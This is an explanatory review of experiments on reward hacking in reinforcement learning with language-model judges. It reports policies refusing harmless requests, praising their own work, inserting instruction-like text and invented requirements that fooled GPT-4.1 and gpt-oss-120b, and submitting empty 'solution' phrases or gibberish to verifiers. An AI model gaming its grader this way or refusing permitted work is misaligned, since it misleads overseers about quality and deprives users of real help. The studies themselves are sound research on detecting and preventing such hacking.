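The largest judge accepted far fewer wrong answers but didn't make the policy more accurate. This small policy also made no clear gain when the answer key supplied the reward, so it may have had little capacity to improve. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points when trained with the key, while its average gain with a judge peaked at 3.7 points. Wang trained for only 150 to 250 steps, and the 7-billion-parameter judge might have failed more completely in a run as long as those of Liu and colleagues.

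Liu and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty would prevent the collapse. They trained the Llama policy with the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge and set the penalty's strength, β, to 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. This range includes the 0.04 that Shao and colleagues used in *DeepSeekMath*. The policy learned similar reward hacking at every setting, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty brought no measurable gain in gold reward.

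### Reasoning judges and the late rise in gold scores

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also ended up with nearly the maximum score from their own judges. But their gold scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues suggest that by then the policies had explored enough to find effective strategies for earning high rewards.

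Reasoning was less effective in the smallest judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters. At that size, the reasoning judge led to a higher peak gold score and less severe hacking than the answer-only judge, but the gold score still declined as training went on.

When the researchers used Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without training it on gold scores, the rewards it gave the policies rose quickly, but the policies' scores from the gold evaluator showed only limited improvement. The judges' training from gpt-oss-120b therefore mattered as well as their ability to reason.

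### What the high-scoring outputs contained

Liu and colleagues then read about 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. They found the same manipulation throughout. The policy refused harmless requests, added text that a judge could mistake for instructions or context from outside the response, and praised its own work. The gold evaluator still gave these outputs high scores.

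Prompt injection is text disguised as instructions. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b to resist it, and the evaluator's prompt already warned against manipulated outputs. The researchers tried changing the prompt's wording, format and structure, and added rules aimed at this strategy, including some in the system prompt, which the model should give higher authority. The gold evaluator still failed to detect the manipulation.

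Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their laws might not hold for policies that could manipulate a reward model. In this experiment, manipulation also worked on the gold evaluator, so the usual sign of overoptimization, a falling gold score, did not appear.

### The same outputs on a public benchmark

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard 2, although this benchmark has different prompts and a different judge. The judge, GPT-4.1, compares two responses instead of scoring one. On creative writing, it preferred the Llama policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, which put this 8-billion-parameter model just above DeepSeek-R1.

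In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to choose the better of two responses. The reasoning judge received a reward of 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for an invalid one. On held-out pairs, the trained reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator 94.8% of the time, while the answer-only judge agreed with it 90.0% of the time. When the judges were used in training, each response's reward was its share of wins within its group. This required so many comparisons that training took about six times as long as with pointwise judges.

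The results followed the same pattern, with severe reward hacking under the answer-only judge and high gold scores under the reasoning judge. The table gives Arena-Hard 2 scores for the two Llama policies trained with reasoning judges and for other models. The scores are percentages and include the benchmark's adjustment for length and formatting.

| Model | Creative writing | Difficult requests |
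|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2 | 38.2 |

Without the adjustment, the pairwise policy won 99.2% of comparisons in creative writing and 97.2% on difficult requests. It often attempted the task but surrounded its answer with manipulative text. In some of this text, it invented extra requirements that its own answer met and the competing answer did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own.

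Arena-Hard requires the judge to write its own answer to a difficult request before comparing the two responses, which should make it less dependent on them. But in one judgment the researchers examined, the judge, GPT-4.1, wrote an answer that already followed the policy's made-up requirements.

These results make Arena-Hard 2 weaker evidence when a policy was trained against a language-model judge. The Qwen team and Lai and colleagues both used it to evaluate their policies. Their training runs and judges were different, and nothing in their results points to this kind of manipulation, but a high score alone can't rule it out.

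The strategy worked less well for the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies, which scored lower on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the base models.

### Why a second judge may make the same mistake

GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses. Arena-Hard can also use Gemini 2.5 as its judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce. A test with judges from several companies would have shown how widely the deception worked.

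Other experiments suggest that using a judge from a different company offers only partial protection. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judge its own answers to school math problems and trained it on those verdicts. The required answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy, measured against a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20%.

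Judges that weren't used in training also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers. A Llama judge accepted 48% before training and 57% after, and a Gemma judge accepted 76% before and 92% after. Even when the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to approve an answer, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 44% to 55%.

Having the judge commit to its own answer first worked much better, reducing the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. On a math problem, the judge can compare its answer with the policy's, but essays and advice have no single correct answer. GPT-4.1's mistake on Arena-Hard also shows that a judge's own attempt can go wrong if the policy has changed the judge's understanding of the task.

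Judges share errors even when no policy is deceiving them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that leading judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between leading judges and a set of open-weight pairwise judges was only 0.07. A panel that mixes the two groups might therefore catch more errors, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that it would still miss those that every judge makes.

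### Which parts of the judge's training mattered

Liu and colleagues changed the judges in several ways to find out why the reasoning judges had produced such high gold scores. They measured each judge's agreement with the gold evaluator using Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold | Policies' gold scores |
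|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Collapse |
| Answer-only, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapse |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Collapse |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Collapse |
| Reasoning, 4B, distillation first | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, distillation first | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the gold evaluator on fixed data poorly predicted the results of training with that judge. The 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge agreed with the gold evaluator more closely than the distilled 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but of the two, only the reasoning judge led to high gold scores when used in training.

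Distillation made the biggest difference among the reasoning judges. At 4 billion parameters, leaving it out lowered agreement with the gold evaluator by less than one point, but policies trained with the resulting judge could earn high rewards only from that judge. Through outcome-only reinforcement learning, the judge had learned to predict the gold evaluator's scores on ordinary responses, but not on the unusual ones that policies produced after long training.

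The experiment used rubrics to test whether a judge that answers without reasoning could benefit from some of the gold evaluator's thinking. For each instruction, gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of criteria, which the 14-billion-parameter judge received during both its own training and the policy's. The rubrics raised an untrained Qwen3-14B's agreement with the gold evaluator from 41.7 to 60.9, but they added only 1.9 points for a judge trained on gold scores, and the policies still hacked the reward.

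*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why rubrics may not be enough. The researchers trained policies on medical and science questions, using a language model as a grader to check each response against a list of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same criteria. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met on medical questions, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. When gpt-oss-120b was the grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

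A better checker reduced the problem, but the rubrics were also incomplete. Even with the stronger checker, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained policy, while judges without them preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers covered more of the rubrics' points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues used three evaluators from different companies and two ways of judging, so they could see this conflict, which a single gold score would not have shown.

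### Longer reasoning gave higher gold scores

Liu and colleagues also varied how much the judges reasoned. They had gpt-oss-120b judge the training responses at low and medium reasoning effort, and trained 8-billion-parameter judges on the shorter reasoning it produced.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens | Agreement with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

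Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high rewards sooner and showed more severe hacking. Policies trained with the medium-effort judge had better gold scores, especially when they started from Qwen2.5, but on average they scored lower than those trained with the high-effort judge.

Some of this difference may come from the training data. The researchers kept an example only if the gold evaluator reached the same verdict as it had at high effort, which left 125,000 examples for the low-effort judge and about 165,000 for each of the others. The low-effort judge's examples were also shorter. The number of examples cannot explain the gap between the medium-effort and high-effort judges, since they had almost the same number.

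The medium-effort judge also had the same agreement score, 86.0, as the 8-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning alone. Policies trained with that 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed, which again suggests that learning from the gold evaluator's reasoning improved a judge in a way the agreement score did not measure.

### Better judgment or shared weaknesses

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold evaluator's reasoning is essential, and that supervising each step of a judge's reasoning may be more valuable than supervising only its verdict. Their results are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a less encouraging explanation.

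Distillation may have taught the judges to reason more carefully, so that simple tricks no longer worked and the policies had to find stronger ones. It may also have made the judges more like the gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, including its mistakes. A policy that learned to deceive such a judge would probably deceive gpt-oss-120b too. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone would keep more of Qwen3's weaknesses, which gpt-oss-120b might not share.

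The Arena-Hard results give some support to the first explanation, because the strategy still deceived GPT-4.1, which had not supplied any of the reasoning. But GPT-4.1 may resemble gpt-oss-120b in other ways. A clearer test would keep the same gold scores and distill the reasoning from a different strong model. If the policies' gold scores still rose, careful reasoning would be the more likely cause. If the scores fell, the more likely cause would be the judges' resemblance to the gold evaluator.

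The choice of gold evaluator may matter for the same reason. Raychev and colleagues used a gold evaluator that gives its verdict without reasoning, and they found that answer-only judges usually produced the better policies in creative writing.

This distinction matters when people supply the labels, because most human preference data record only which response someone chose. Developers can distill gpt-oss-120b's reasoning because it is written out, but a judge trained on human choices has to learn from the verdicts alone or from another model's reasoning. In this experiment, policies trained with the verdict-only reasoning judges collapsed, and nobody tested reasoning from a model other than the gold evaluator. Human explanations of preferences, such as those in HelpSteer3, are closer to what the successful judges received, though they are much shorter than a model's full reasoning.

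### What the gold scores can still show

The gold evaluator's failure weakens some findings more than others. When an answer-only judge gave a policy's outputs a 9 and the gold evaluator scored them very low, at least one of the two was badly wrong. The gold evaluator was much larger, reasoned at length and had supplied the labels, so the disagreement is good evidence that the policy had exploited the smaller judge.

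High scores from both judges are harder to interpret, because the policy may have either improved or deceived them. Here, only reading the outputs showed which had happened. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that the answer-only judges failed, but not that the reasoning judges succeeded in a way that matters to users.

The distilled judges did continue to agree with the gold evaluator on outputs very unlike their training data, which the other judges could not do. A smaller judge that copied an evaluator this faithfully would be valuable if policies could not deceive the evaluator. But the gold evaluator here was gpt-oss-120b, and the judges also copied its failure to recognize manipulation.

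Some of the early improvement may have been real. The gold scores rose slowly before the sharp increase, and a policy from that slower period might have been more helpful than the original model. Human ratings of outputs from several stages of training could have shown whether it was.

### No classifier in the comparison

All the judges in the Meta and Yale study were generative. The pointwise answer-only judge was the closest to a classifier, but it learned absolute scores instead of preferences between pairs. Its prompt also contained instructions, including the warning about manipulation.

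A classifier might have failed differently, because it doesn't follow written instructions when it scores a response, so text that imitates instructions could affect it less. It could still learn to score such text highly by mistake, and the policies might have learned to exploit other weaknesses, such as a preference for long or confident responses. Since the answer-only judges collapsed, it is plausible that a classifier would have too, but we can't tell from the study whether it would have collapsed earlier or later than they did.

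*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) compares different types of reward models by the policies they train. Its method, LatentRM, writes reasoning before producing a single numerical score, and trains that reasoning to make the score more accurate. The paper reports that LatentRM led to better policies than classifiers, generative reward models and earlier combinations of the two, on tasks ranging from open-ended conversation to complex reasoning.

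## Reasoning and answer-only judges in creative writing: the SynthLabs and Stanford experiment

In the Meta and Yale experiment, the gold evaluator gave its highest scores to policies trained with reasoning judges. Raychev and colleagues, at the AI company SynthLabs and Stanford University, ran a similar experiment on short stories and found nearly the opposite. Their reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test, but the gold evaluator usually preferred policies trained with answer-only judges. That evaluator has a lot in common with the answer-only judges, which may partly explain the result.

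### From Reddit votes to a gold evaluator

The gold evaluator was trained on votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to a prompt. Raw vote counts are a poor guide to quality, partly because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) therefore paired stories only if the one with more votes was posted later. They required at least 10 votes per story and a clear margin in votes. The story with more votes was still longer in 65% of the pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the result.

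This filtering mattered more than the amount of data. Without the rule about posting times, the team had nine times as many pairs, but a small classifier trained on them reached only 65% accuracy. Without the length correction, accuracy stopped at 70% and the classifier usually chose the longer story.

Raychev and colleagues trained their gold evaluator, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on the filtered pairs. It agrees with the votes 79% of the time. It answers without reasoning, which kept the cost of evaluation down. They used it to label about 21,800 more pairs, then trained the smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels. They used supervised training for the answer-only judges and GRPO for the reasoning judges.

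### A large gain in accuracy from reinforcement learning

The researchers tried several ways to train the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, including STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning leads to the right answer.

| Training of the 4B reasoning judge | Agreement with gold (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0 |
| STaR | 60.7 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | 64.7 |
| GRPO | 83.2 |

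GRPO added 23 points, far more than the one to three points it usually added to DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 after distillation. This judge had more room to improve because it started only ten points above chance, with no prior training on the voters' preferences.

Distillation probably did little because the teacher, an ordinary Qwen3-32B, hadn't learned that taste either. The gold evaluator wasn't the teacher because it writes no reasoning to copy. Fein and colleagues found a similar result with LitBench. Their generative judge agreed with the votes 78% of the time when it gave only an answer, matching their best classifier, but 72% of the time when it was trained to write an explanation in the style of GPT-4.1 before answering.

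Raychev and colleagues also added a consistency bonus to the reasoning judges' reward, but it had no effect. If most verdicts on a pair were right in both orders, each correct judgment received a reward of 2 instead of 1. GRPO compares judgments only within one order of one pair, and it divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. The bonus doubles every correct reward in that group, so it doubles the standard deviation too and cancels out. If six of eight judgments are right, each correct one has an advantage of 0.58 with or without the bonus.

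At every size, the trained reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the answer-only judge did. A majority vote over 5 or 16 judgments raised accuracy slightly, but the researchers judged that it took too much compute to use in policy training.

### Online DPO and Elo ratings

The policies, also Qwen3 models, learned through online DPO. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, but in online DPO the policy writes new pairs at every step, so the judge has to assess stories that change as the policy learns. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared the two stories in both orders, and the program discarded the pair if the verdicts canceled out.

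For each remaining pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (L_preferred − L_rejected))

where L is the logarithm of a story's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the frozen reference model. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β × L in place of a reward model's score. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred story more likely, relative to the reference, than the rejected one.

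A smaller β allows the policy to move further. At the start both values of L are zero and the loss is 0.69. To reduce the loss to 0.31, the difference between the two values of L has to reach 10 if β is 0.1, but 50 if β is 0.02, the value used in the main runs.

To track quality, the researchers collected stories from the policy every ten steps and had the gold evaluator compare stories from different runs and stages. They turned the results into Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected win rate:

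P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Equal ratings mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 126 points means 67%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The researchers also calculated ratings from each training judge's verdicts. These ratings are on separate scales, so 1,500 from a training judge can't be compared with 1,500 from the gold evaluator.

### Answer-only judges usually train better policies

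The researchers trained two policies for each of eight combinations of policy size and judge size, one with an answer-only judge and the other with a reasoning judge. The table shows how much higher the answer-only policy's best gold rating was, and the win rate that the difference implies.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead in Elo (95% interval) | Implied win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45 |
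| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85 |

The answer-only judge led in seven of the eight settings, and its lead averaged 126 points across all eight. Using each run's five highest ratings instead of only its best lowers the average lead to 107 points, and the answer-only judge still leads in the same seven settings. The intervals exclude zero in five settings, but they cover only the uncertainty in the gold evaluator's comparisons. Each policy comes from one training run, so repeating the runs could change the smaller gaps.

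With the 4-billion-parameter judge, the answer-only judge's lead over the reasoning judge grew with the size of the policy. Larger policies peaked earlier under the reasoning judge. The two smallest peaked near the end of the run, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. Larger policies may find a reasoning judge's weaknesses sooner, or they may simply learn faster.

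The 4-billion-parameter policy shows clear overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Going by the gold ratings, the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one.

Averaged over the eight settings, policies trained with reasoning judges ended 130 points below their peak rating, and those trained with answer-only judges ended 60 points below. Some decline is inevitable because the peak is the highest of about 47 noisy ratings. The noise can be large, and one policy's rating jumped from 414 to 542 in ten steps. A drop of 60 points is therefore weak evidence that the answer-only policies got worse.

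### The most accurate checkpoint was not the best reward

The researchers also saved copies of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge during its training and used each copy to train a policy. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 71.5% after 200 steps, 79.2% after 250 and 82.3% after 300. The copy from step 250 produced a better policy than the more accurate copy from step 300.

This is more direct evidence than the comparison between the two kinds of judge, because the judge's size, format and training method stay the same. Rewarding only the verdict may have gradually made the reasoning worse, as it did in some of the Qwen and StepFun experiments, but Raychev and colleagues didn't examine the reasoning. The result could also be due to chance, since they didn't repeat the runs.

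This result gives developers a reason to save several versions of a judge and test them in short policy runs. Doing so takes more compute than choosing the version with the highest accuracy, but in this experiment accuracy kept rising after the judge's usefulness had apparently stopped improving.

### Larger judges help, even above the size of the policy

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, larger answer-only judges produced better results, up to 14 billion parameters. The policy's peak gold rating was 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge did only slightly better, peaking at 1,736.

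Reasoning judges benefited less consistently from increased size. The 8-billion-parameter judge led to a peak of 1,507, compared with 1,451 for the 14-billion-parameter judge. In a formula fitted to all the runs, doubling the judge's size went with a gain of 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Doubling the policy's size went with a gain of 176 points for answer-only judges and 119 for reasoning judges. The formula has six constants fitted to only 16 runs, so it summarizes this experiment and may not apply to others.

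Wang's math experiment supports using a better judge but shows that size is a rough guide to quality. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, policies fooled a judge less if it had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training began (rank correlation −0.69). Judges of similar size differed widely. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose 37% of the way from its starting level to 100%. The figure was 67% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 85% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge. These judges all answered without reasoning, and none had been specially trained as a judge.

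### Why accuracy can fail to predict training results

Accuracy counts all of a judge's mistakes equally, but some mistakes affect training more than others. Raychev and colleagues show that reversing the label on a pair changes the DPO update by an amount that depends on the pair. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore move a policy in different directions if they err on different stories. The judges also discard different pairs, since they contradict themselves on different ones.

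Some mistakes can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified policy that learns from numerical rewards. In the simplest case, the push toward a response equals its current probability multiplied by how far its reward is above average. Suppose half of a policy's stories are bad, 49% are mediocre and 1% are excellent, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.255, which gives these pushes:

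| Story | Push with correct rewards | Push if mediocre stories get 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | −0.128 | −0.005 |
| Mediocre | 0.120 | −0.005 |
| Excellent | 0.007 | 0.010 |

With correct rewards, the policy moves mostly toward mediocre stories because it already writes so many of them, and it can stay stuck there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives mediocre stories zero reward moves the policy toward excellent stories instead, even though that reward model would do worse on an accuracy test. Errors on stories that the policy almost never writes have little effect in this analysis, at least while those stories stay rare.

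Shang and colleagues used these ideas to design accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. The new measures usually predicted the quality of trained policies better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that two equally good starting policies can need different reward models, because a policy learns slowly when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything that policy writes. The paper concludes that evaluations of reward models must take the policy into account.

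Experiments with classifiers support the same conclusion. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models, mostly by having each pick the best of 16 responses. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results (0.87). They then used 17 classifiers to train a policy with PPO. Classifiers with very low benchmark scores led to worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good ones. Results fell sharply when the classifier and the policy came from different starting models, even if the classifier had a top score.

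That mismatch can't explain the reversal in creative writing, where every judge and policy was a Qwen3 model. But reasoning judges may have lost more accuracy than answer-only judges when they switched from judging people's stories to judging the policy's. The researchers couldn't check this because their records don't reliably pair the judges' verdicts with the gold evaluator's verdicts on the same stories.

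### Doubts about the gold ratings

The ratings depend on a model that learned from Reddit votes on human stories. Fein and colleagues tested how well a similar model judges stories written by AI. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote stories for 40 prompts, and the best LitBench classifier selected the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 64 stories for each prompt. People preferred the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. The classifier had agreed with Reddit votes on 78% of pairs, almost the same as the gold evaluator's 79%. It therefore judged AI stories better than chance but much less reliably than its agreement with Reddit votes suggests, even though people were comparing the stories it scored highest and lowest. Stories from a policy trained against a judge may be even harder to assess.

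Raychev and colleagues also had a second model, Qwen3-235B, compare some of the policies at their peaks. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%.

| Policy and judge | Answer-only wins, second model | Wins implied by gold ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 4B and 4B | 17 of 40 | about 27 of 40 |
| 4B and 14B | 25 of 40 | about 33 of 40 |
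| Both | 42 of 80 | about 60 of 80 |

The researchers call this inconclusive, and the test is too small to show which policies were better. But it suggests that the difference was much smaller with the second model than with the gold evaluator. Some shrinkage is expected because the peaks were chosen using the gold evaluator. The second model also had different instructions, which included considering originality, coherence and other qualities.

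Another reason for doubt is that the answer-only policy's stories were repetitive. When policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories it wrote at its peak began with the same line. They also repeated more lines than the stories from the reasoning judge's policy. A pairwise judge compares two stories written for one prompt, so it can't detect that the same opening appears under hundreds of other prompts. The gold evaluator can't either, but a reader who used the policy more than once would quickly notice.

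No people rated the trained policies' stories, so we can't tell from this experiment which kind of judge led to better writing. It does show that a judge's agreement with an evaluator on a fixed test may not predict how that evaluator rates the policy trained with the judge.

### How the design differs from the Meta and Yale study

The two experiments follow the same plan but differ in almost every detail that could affect the comparison between judges.

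| | Meta and Yale | SynthLabs and Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Gold evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, reasons at length | Qwen3-32B trained on Reddit votes, answers only |
| Training of reasoning judges | Distillation from gold, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Judging | Mostly one response at a time | Two stories at a time |
| Tasks | General instructions | Short stories |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
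| Policies | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | Qwen3 |
| Judges behind the highest gold ratings | Reasoning | Answer-only, in seven of eight settings |

The results conflict less than the last row suggests. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and the policies trained with those judges collapsed. The reasoning judges in the creative-writing study were trained the same way, and their policies declined more than the others. Neither experiment much supports using a reasoning judge that learned only from verdicts. The successful judges in the Meta and Yale study had learned from the gold evaluator's written reasoning, which wasn't possible in the creative-writing study because its gold evaluator wrote none.

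*UniCreative* (2026), another creative-writing project, also gave its judge supervised training on preference data, and credits this with keeping the judge's reasoning stable. The judge is a pairwise reward model that writes criteria for each request before choosing a response, which the paper claims makes it harder to exploit than a classifier. Raychev and colleagues tested only how distillation affected accuracy, with poor results, and never trained a policy with the distilled judge.

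Policies trained with answer-only judges collapsed in the Meta and Yale study but mostly kept their high ratings in the story-writing experiment. The length of training may explain some of the difference. The Meta and Yale policies learned from at least 1.2 million responses over a full run, while the story-writing policies learned from about 177,000. The four best answer-only runs in the story-writing experiment reached their highest ratings between steps 420 and 460, so they may still have been improving when the experiment stopped.

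A separate test of β supports this explanation. With an answer-only judge, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, though not every reduction helped. If the policies had already been exploiting the judge, loosening this restraint should have lowered their gold ratings. The main runs used a β of 0.02, ten times the value that worked best, so they probably stopped well short of the point where an answer-only judge fails.

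### Does a good judge just resemble the gold evaluator?

The Meta and Yale results did not show whether the successful judges had learned to judge well or just shared the gold evaluator's mistakes. Shared mistakes could also explain the creative-writing results.

In the creative-writing study, the answer-only judges most resembled the gold evaluator. They came from the same model family, gave the same kind of verdict and were trained by the same supervised method. In both studies, the reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning resembled the gold evaluator less and did worse.

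Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) give independent evidence that resemblance can affect ratings. They trained small models on text written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the small models' output. GPT-4o and Gemini each favored the model trained on its own writing, with an average bias score of 24% for one small model and 28% for another. The score would be 24% if, for example, each judge gave the model trained on its writing a 62% win rate and the other judge gave that model 38%. Between GPT-4o and Llama, however, the bias was close to zero. The parallel is only partial, because the small models learned from the judges' writing rather than from their ratings.

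The creative-writing results count against the simplest version of this explanation, that the gold evaluator just favors policies trained by judges that answer without reasoning. If that were true, it should have favored them when the judges were untrained too. But with untrained 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked higher, at 542 compared with 476. After the judges were trained, the policy trained by the answer-only judge peaked higher, at 961 compared with 803. The shared format can't explain this reversal alone, but a similarity that came from training the same way on the gold evaluator's labels could.

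The benefit of larger judges fits both explanations. A 14-billion-parameter judge is closer in size to the 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator than a smaller one is, but it's probably also better at judging stories. The results from the second evaluator are ambiguous too. The answer-only judges' lead shrank under this evaluator, which hadn't supplied the labels, as we'd expect if the lead came partly from resemblance to the gold evaluator. But the second evaluator was also a Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning.

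Raychev and colleagues suggest a more specific mechanism: when a policy's stories differ greatly from those in the training data, the judges may revert to the preferences they had before training. The gold evaluator might do the same. If it shares those older preferences with the answer-only judges, the evaluator and judges would keep agreeing for reasons unrelated to the Reddit votes. To test this, they propose comparing the gold evaluator with the original Qwen3-32B on stories from early and late in a run. If the two models agree more on the late stories, the fine-tuning has less influence on the evaluator's judgments of those stories.

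Researchers could test the broader explanation by training a second gold evaluator on the same Reddit votes, this time having it reason before each verdict, and using it to rate the existing stories. If the reasoning judges' policies scored higher, the original gold evaluator's resemblance to the answer-only judges would explain much of the original result. If the answer-only judges' policies still scored higher, the gold evaluator's format would be a less likely explanation. Human readers could settle which stories are better, but they would need to read several from each policy to notice a repeated opening line.

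## Finding and repairing a reward model's flaws before they are exploited

The Meta and Yale team found its gold evaluator's weakness by reading outputs after the policies had exploited it. Other researchers look for flaws before training a policy, either by testing the reward model on bad answers or by training a second model to fool it. These tests can predict which flaw a policy will exploit first, and retraining the reward model on the flaws they find can delay reward hacking. But the repairs rarely last, because policies tend to find other flaws.

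### Verifiers that accept answers with no content

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an especially simple flaw that they found when one of their training runs collapsed. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was judging the policy's responses against reference answers. The policy stopped answering the questions and wrote only short phrases of the kind that introduce a solution, and the judge kept marking them correct.

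The researchers then gave various judges ten empty responses, including a blank space, single punctuation marks, and phrases in several languages that announce a solution without giving one. On questions from many subjects, the Qwen judge accepted these responses 51% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. Asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped considerably, perhaps because a judge that sees the question may start solving it and attribute its own work to the response.

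*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such flaws matter in training. The researchers fine-tuned a small reasoning model to check math answers that a rule-based program had rejected. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the model recognized from 49% to 62% and also improved its precision. But after about 450 training iterations, the policy's reward from this verifier rose sharply while its reward from GPT-4o, the gold evaluator, fell sharply. The policy was submitting single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. With the original, less accurate model as the verifier, no hacking appeared, and the policy's best average score on math tests was 57.3, compared with 55.6 with the fine-tuned verifier.

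Testing the two verifiers on bad answers did not fully explain the difference. The original model wrongly accepted answers consisting of symbols 23.6% of the time, not much less than the fine-tuned model's 29.5%, yet the policy never exploited the original model.

A third verifier, xVerify, which gives its verdict without reasoning, resisted nearly all the attacks. In training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that verifiers that write out their reasoning are easier to fool because a bad answer can mislead that reasoning. In the Meta and Yale study, the judges that wrote no reasoning failed first, but they had to assess quality without a reference answer.

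### Exposure

A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes tries it and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two rates into a measure they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share showing the pattern × share of those wrongly accepted

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step, and 2% of them cite an invented authority as proof that they are correct, without solving the problem. If the judge accepts 61% of these, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1 wrongly rewarded responses per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that appears in only 0.5% of responses, has an exposure of about 1.2, so the policy will probably exploit the first pattern sooner.

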